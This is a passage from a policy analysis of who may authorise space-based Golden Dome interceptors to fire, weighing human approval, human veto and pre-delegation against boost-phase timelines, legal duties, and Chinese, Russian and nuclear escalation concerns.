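In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide, although officials may already be working from a different one.

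The memorandum could push the revision in either direction, because it tells agencies both to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and to ensure that people can monitor and correct AI systems. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried update and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security argued that the directive needs tighter definitions more than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse its categories.

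NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it allows supervised weapons to fire without approval. Either the official was using the phrase loosely or the department's practice is stricter than its written rule. If the practice is stricter, an interceptor has to wait for a human to approve the shot.

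Congress may put some of these rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would codify the standard of human judgement and the review process. It would also require a way to intervene in or end an engagement, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a database of failures and near misses. For a tracking satellite, keeping such records could mean storing the images behind each track. The draft assigns performance checks to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

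### Golden Dome's declared plan

General Guetlein told an audience in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 August that he wants operators to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). AI would mainly combine data from many sensors, but it would also help choose a weapon for each threat and assess the result. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying on 14 September that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, wants to go further. She thinks defence against massed missiles needs command systems that decide without human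 input.

Guetlein's remarks cover what the machine should be able to do, but not who may select each setting or under what conditions. The weapons control orders used in ordinary air defence are a partial model for such rules. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. These orders set how much evidence is needed to fire, but not who weighs it, as Guetlein's dial does. Golden Dome needs rules for both, because a fully automated system under "weapons tight" could be safer than a hurried officer under "weapons free".

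A group of companies called the Command and Control Coalition is writing the software. Its members are accountable to one another for meeting deadlines, according to *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (Guetlein, 2026). The group reportedly has nine members, though the statement gives neither a number nor names. Mutual accountability may help the companies make their products work together, but it does not settle who is responsible for a rule about when to fire.

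Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the programme's contract awards for a rule on who authorises an engagement, a model for rehearsing it or a test of whether it works. They found none, though secret contracts may already cover some of this work. They want the government to specify this part of the system itself and hire a neutral company to integrate it, so that no supplier controls it. Their proposal would also bring business to contractors that, by their own account, are waiting for it.

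It is clearer which command will use the system. *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (Vergun, 2026) reports that US Northern Command, which defends North America, activated Joint Task Force Gold in April as Golden Dome's operational arm. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that his office builds to Northern Command's requirements and that the command has sent him a major general. A senator at the hearing remarked on Guetlein's "extraordinary authorities", but these come with his job of running the programme and do not show whether he can authorise firing.

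Northern Command already directs the defence of the United States with ground-based interceptors, so its commander, or the commander's delegate, would most likely hold engagement authority. Space Command also has a claim because it is responsible for military operations in orbit, as does Indo-Pacific Command because a shot at a North Korean missile during boost would take place in its region. The commands would have to settle who holds authority before a launch, because there would be only 120 or 220 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

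After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon disclosed that two Air Force generals could order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the president. The public does not know which posts hold similar authority for Golden Dome, or on what condition.

### One ambiguous launch

The arrangement for authorising an engagement matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, if North Korea announces a satellite launch for a certain week and a liquid-fuelled rocket rises the evening before, the rocket might be carrying the satellite early or might be an ICBM. In November 2023, North Korea launched a satellite more than an hour before its announced period began.

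The next table uses the American Physical Society's timings to show how long an officer would have. The first column assumes a liquid-fuelled rocket that the nearest interceptor needs 150 seconds to reach. The second assumes a solid-fuelled rocket and an interceptor 100 seconds away. The evidence times add Lamb's minimum of 30 seconds for recognising an attacking ICBM.

| Seconds after launch | Liquid-fuelled rocket | Solid-fuelled rocket |
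|---|---|---|
| First track good enough to fire on | 65 | 45 |
| Good evidence of what the rocket is | 95 or later | 75 or later |
| Last moment to release the interceptor | 135 | 65 |
| Time left for an informed decision | 40 at most | None |

If a person must approve each shot, the officer with engagement authority sees the track, the brightness of the plume, whether a second satellite's data match, and the launch notice. The most useful clue is probably the heading. North Korea launches its satellites south over the Yellow Sea, while an ICBM aimed at the United States would go roughly north-east. By 95 seconds the officer may be able to see that the rocket is heading south and refuse the shot. If the officer does not respond, the system does not fire, and later defences would have to stop a real missile. An officer who approves a wrong shot is accountable for it, together with the commander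 who delegated the authority.

With a human veto, the officer has the same evidence, but the software assigns an interceptor and releases it by 135 seconds unless someone objects. An interceptor that accepts an abort order could still turn away almost until impact, at 285 seconds. That would give the officer up to 190 seconds after the first good evidence to call it off, compared with 40 to approve a shot. Aborting would waste the interceptor and perhaps cause some alarm in the country below.

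Responsibility is harder to assign when a system fires unless an officer vetoes the strike. The officer did not choose to fire, but an inquiry would ask why they did not stop the strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The experiments on supervisors suggest that people who have the right to object may still miss errors. An inquiry should therefore judge the officer by what the screen displayed and for how long.

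Under pre-delegation to a lower commander, the officer on duty can fire without asking anyone senior if written conditions are met. The conditions might require that two satellites agree, that no launch notice applies and that the rocket is heading for the United States. Under pre-delegation to a machine, software checks the same list. The two could differ in the case of the early launch. Software that reads the notice literally would treat it as void because the rocket left outside the announced period, while an officer might remember that North Korea has launched early before. The heading condition would still prevent the software from firing on the satellite launch, provided that the software has to wait until the heading is known.

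No rule that requires waiting that long would allow a hit on the solid-fuelled rocket. Approving the shot sooner would be a guess, whether a person or the software did it. The real decision would be that of the commander who chose, perhaps months earlier, to fire at unidentified rockets from that country. That commander should answer for a mistake, along with the people who wrote the conditions and the officials who approved the weapon.

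The published rules assign responsibility to people in general terms. The White House memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level, and the official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Neither source specifies how to divide blame when a supplier's detector, a coalition member's software and a commander's rule all contributed to an error. The records that the Senate committee wants would at least let investigators determine which failed.

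### Arguments for and against pre-delegation

Besides speeding up decisions, pre-delegation gives the people who write the rules time to consult lawyers and engineers, argue about hard cases and test the rules on thousands of simulated launches. Different crews will then treat the same evidence in the same way. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for weapons in orbit to be written early and exercised long before anyone needs them.

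In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons for air defence, because Soviet bombers might have arrived before anyone could reach him. Authorising the use of an orbital interceptor in advance is a smaller step, because it carries no nuclear warhead.

Limiting how long the authority lasts would greatly reduce the risk of shooting at a harmless launch. Countries other than the United States make more than 100 orbital launches a year. If a fully automatic defence misread one harmless launch in 1,000, it would shoot at one about every ten years. If commanders switched it on for only two weeks a year, about four launches would occur in that time, and it would shoot at a harmless one about every 260 years. This assumes the error rate stays the same in a crisis, which is optimistic because an opponent may then be launching rockets designed to confuse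 the system.

The main objection concerns who controls the dial. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would then refuse, and what happens once an opponent learns what changes the dial's setting. Guetlein has not answered these questions in published remarks.

One way an opponent could exploit the setting is to keep everything calm before a surprise attack. The system would still be at its peacetime setting, so it would respond most slowly to the first missiles. That hardly matters in midcourse, where people have minutes to raise the setting, but a boost-phase defence has to be at the right setting already. The plan therefore suits a war that builds up gradually better than a sudden strike.

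An opponent could instead provoke automation by staging a large missile exercise, waiting for the automation setting to rise, and then launching cheap research rockets for the interceptors to chase. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent Congress from judging whether the rule is sensible.

Some safeguards would reduce these problems. A higher setting could expire after a few hours unless a commander renewed it. The decision to raise the setting could depend on a political judgement about the crisis instead of a count of launches, because an opponent can manipulate the count. The rules should also specify what happens to a track that fits no category, such as one that could be either a launch or satellite debris. Holding fire and alerting a person is the safer default in peacetime, though it would let some missiles through in a war.

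### Legal duties

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. An attacking missile is plainly a lawful target, but the defender must check that it is a missile and consider where the debris will fall, including a live warhead that could fall short of its target and land in an allied country.

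Which precautions are "feasible" depends on the time available, so the law may accept a briefer check during boost. But designers and commanders helped create the shortage of time by choosing to attack during boost, so they have to take precautions earlier. For example, they can exclude areas where a warhead would fall on a city, or keep automatic fire off during a scheduled crewed launch. The duties apply to people, and a commander who activates an autonomous weapon needs good reason to expect that it will act lawfully.

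The first shot would probably come before a war had begun. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and a satellite launch is not an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse the shot. Governments have sometimes settled such cases by paying compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability.

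The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons such as non-nuclear interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based missile defences until the United States withdrew from it in 2002. The 1967 treaty also makes a government responsible for what its companies do in space, so a government that hired a private operator would still be responsible.

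A 1972 convention requires a country to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault, but for damage to another country's space object in space only if it was at fault. A country whose interceptor fell on a village could therefore face a claim even if the shot was justified, although it is unclear how far the convention covers deliberate military action.

### Chinese and Russian positions

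China and Russia object to the weapons more than to their automation. In a joint statement in May 2025, they condemned Golden Dome as destabilising, partly because of its plans for weapons in orbit. Since 2008 they have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which would rule out orbital interceptors. The United States replies that such a treaty would be unverifiable and would not cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which China and Russia have both tested.

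Russia's conduct also weakens its case. In 2024 it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials say Russia is developing such a weapon to destroy satellites. General Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has said that launching it would violate the Outer Space Treaty, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

China told a UN meeting in 2022 that it wants to ban an "unacceptable" class of autonomous weapons. Its criteria include that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it kills indiscriminately. A missile interceptor with an abort command would fall outside this class, so China could build one without contradicting its position. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each country should choose its own form of human control. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023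 and 2024. Neither country has published a rule as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare how their crews would handle an ambiguous launch.

### Nuclear command and escalation

The firmest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. A US defence law of December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and included no means of checking compliance. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not joined either statement.

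The Senate committee's draft would go further and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Golden Dome could fire automatically without breaking any of these commitments, because its interceptors are not nuclear. But the president also relies on the satellites that guide those interceptors to learn whether an attack has begun. If software wrongly labels a rocket as an ICBM, the error can reach both the interceptors and the people advising on retaliation, so a president with full control of the nuclear decision may still base it on that error. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review came closest to covering this problem, because it promised human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the decision as well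 as executing it.

A defensive error could also provoke the other side to escalate. If software mistook a fire for a missile salvo, dozens of interceptors might ignite their engines above Russia or China. Crews there would see hot objects accelerating in low orbit and could conclude that an attack on their satellites had started. Even raising the level of automation could alarm an opponent who noticed it. A limited defence works best against the few missiles an opponent has left after a first strike, so switching it to automatic in a crisis may look like preparation for a first strike.

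Another reason for caution is that the advanced missiles of China and Russia can all carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, according to Guetlein's testimony. No infrared sensor can distinguish the two during boost, so a defender has to treat every missile as nuclear. A country that fired a conventional missile may not expect that response.

Defences can also reduce the pressure to escalate. Guetlein argues that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" for US leaders. A president who expects to stop a single missile has less reason to retaliate before it lands. The argument is reasonable for a small attack but weak for a Russian salvo that the system could not stop.

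Waiting proved valuable on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, but a boost-phase defence could not have waited that long to fire.

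Better launch notices would make such mistakes less likely with little effort. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to tell each other at least 24 hours before testing long-range ballistic missiles. China has no such standing agreement with the United States, although it gave some notice before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024. A notice helps only if it reaches the officer or program that decides whether to fire, and if every notice were accepted as true, an attacker could easily disguise a strike as a test.
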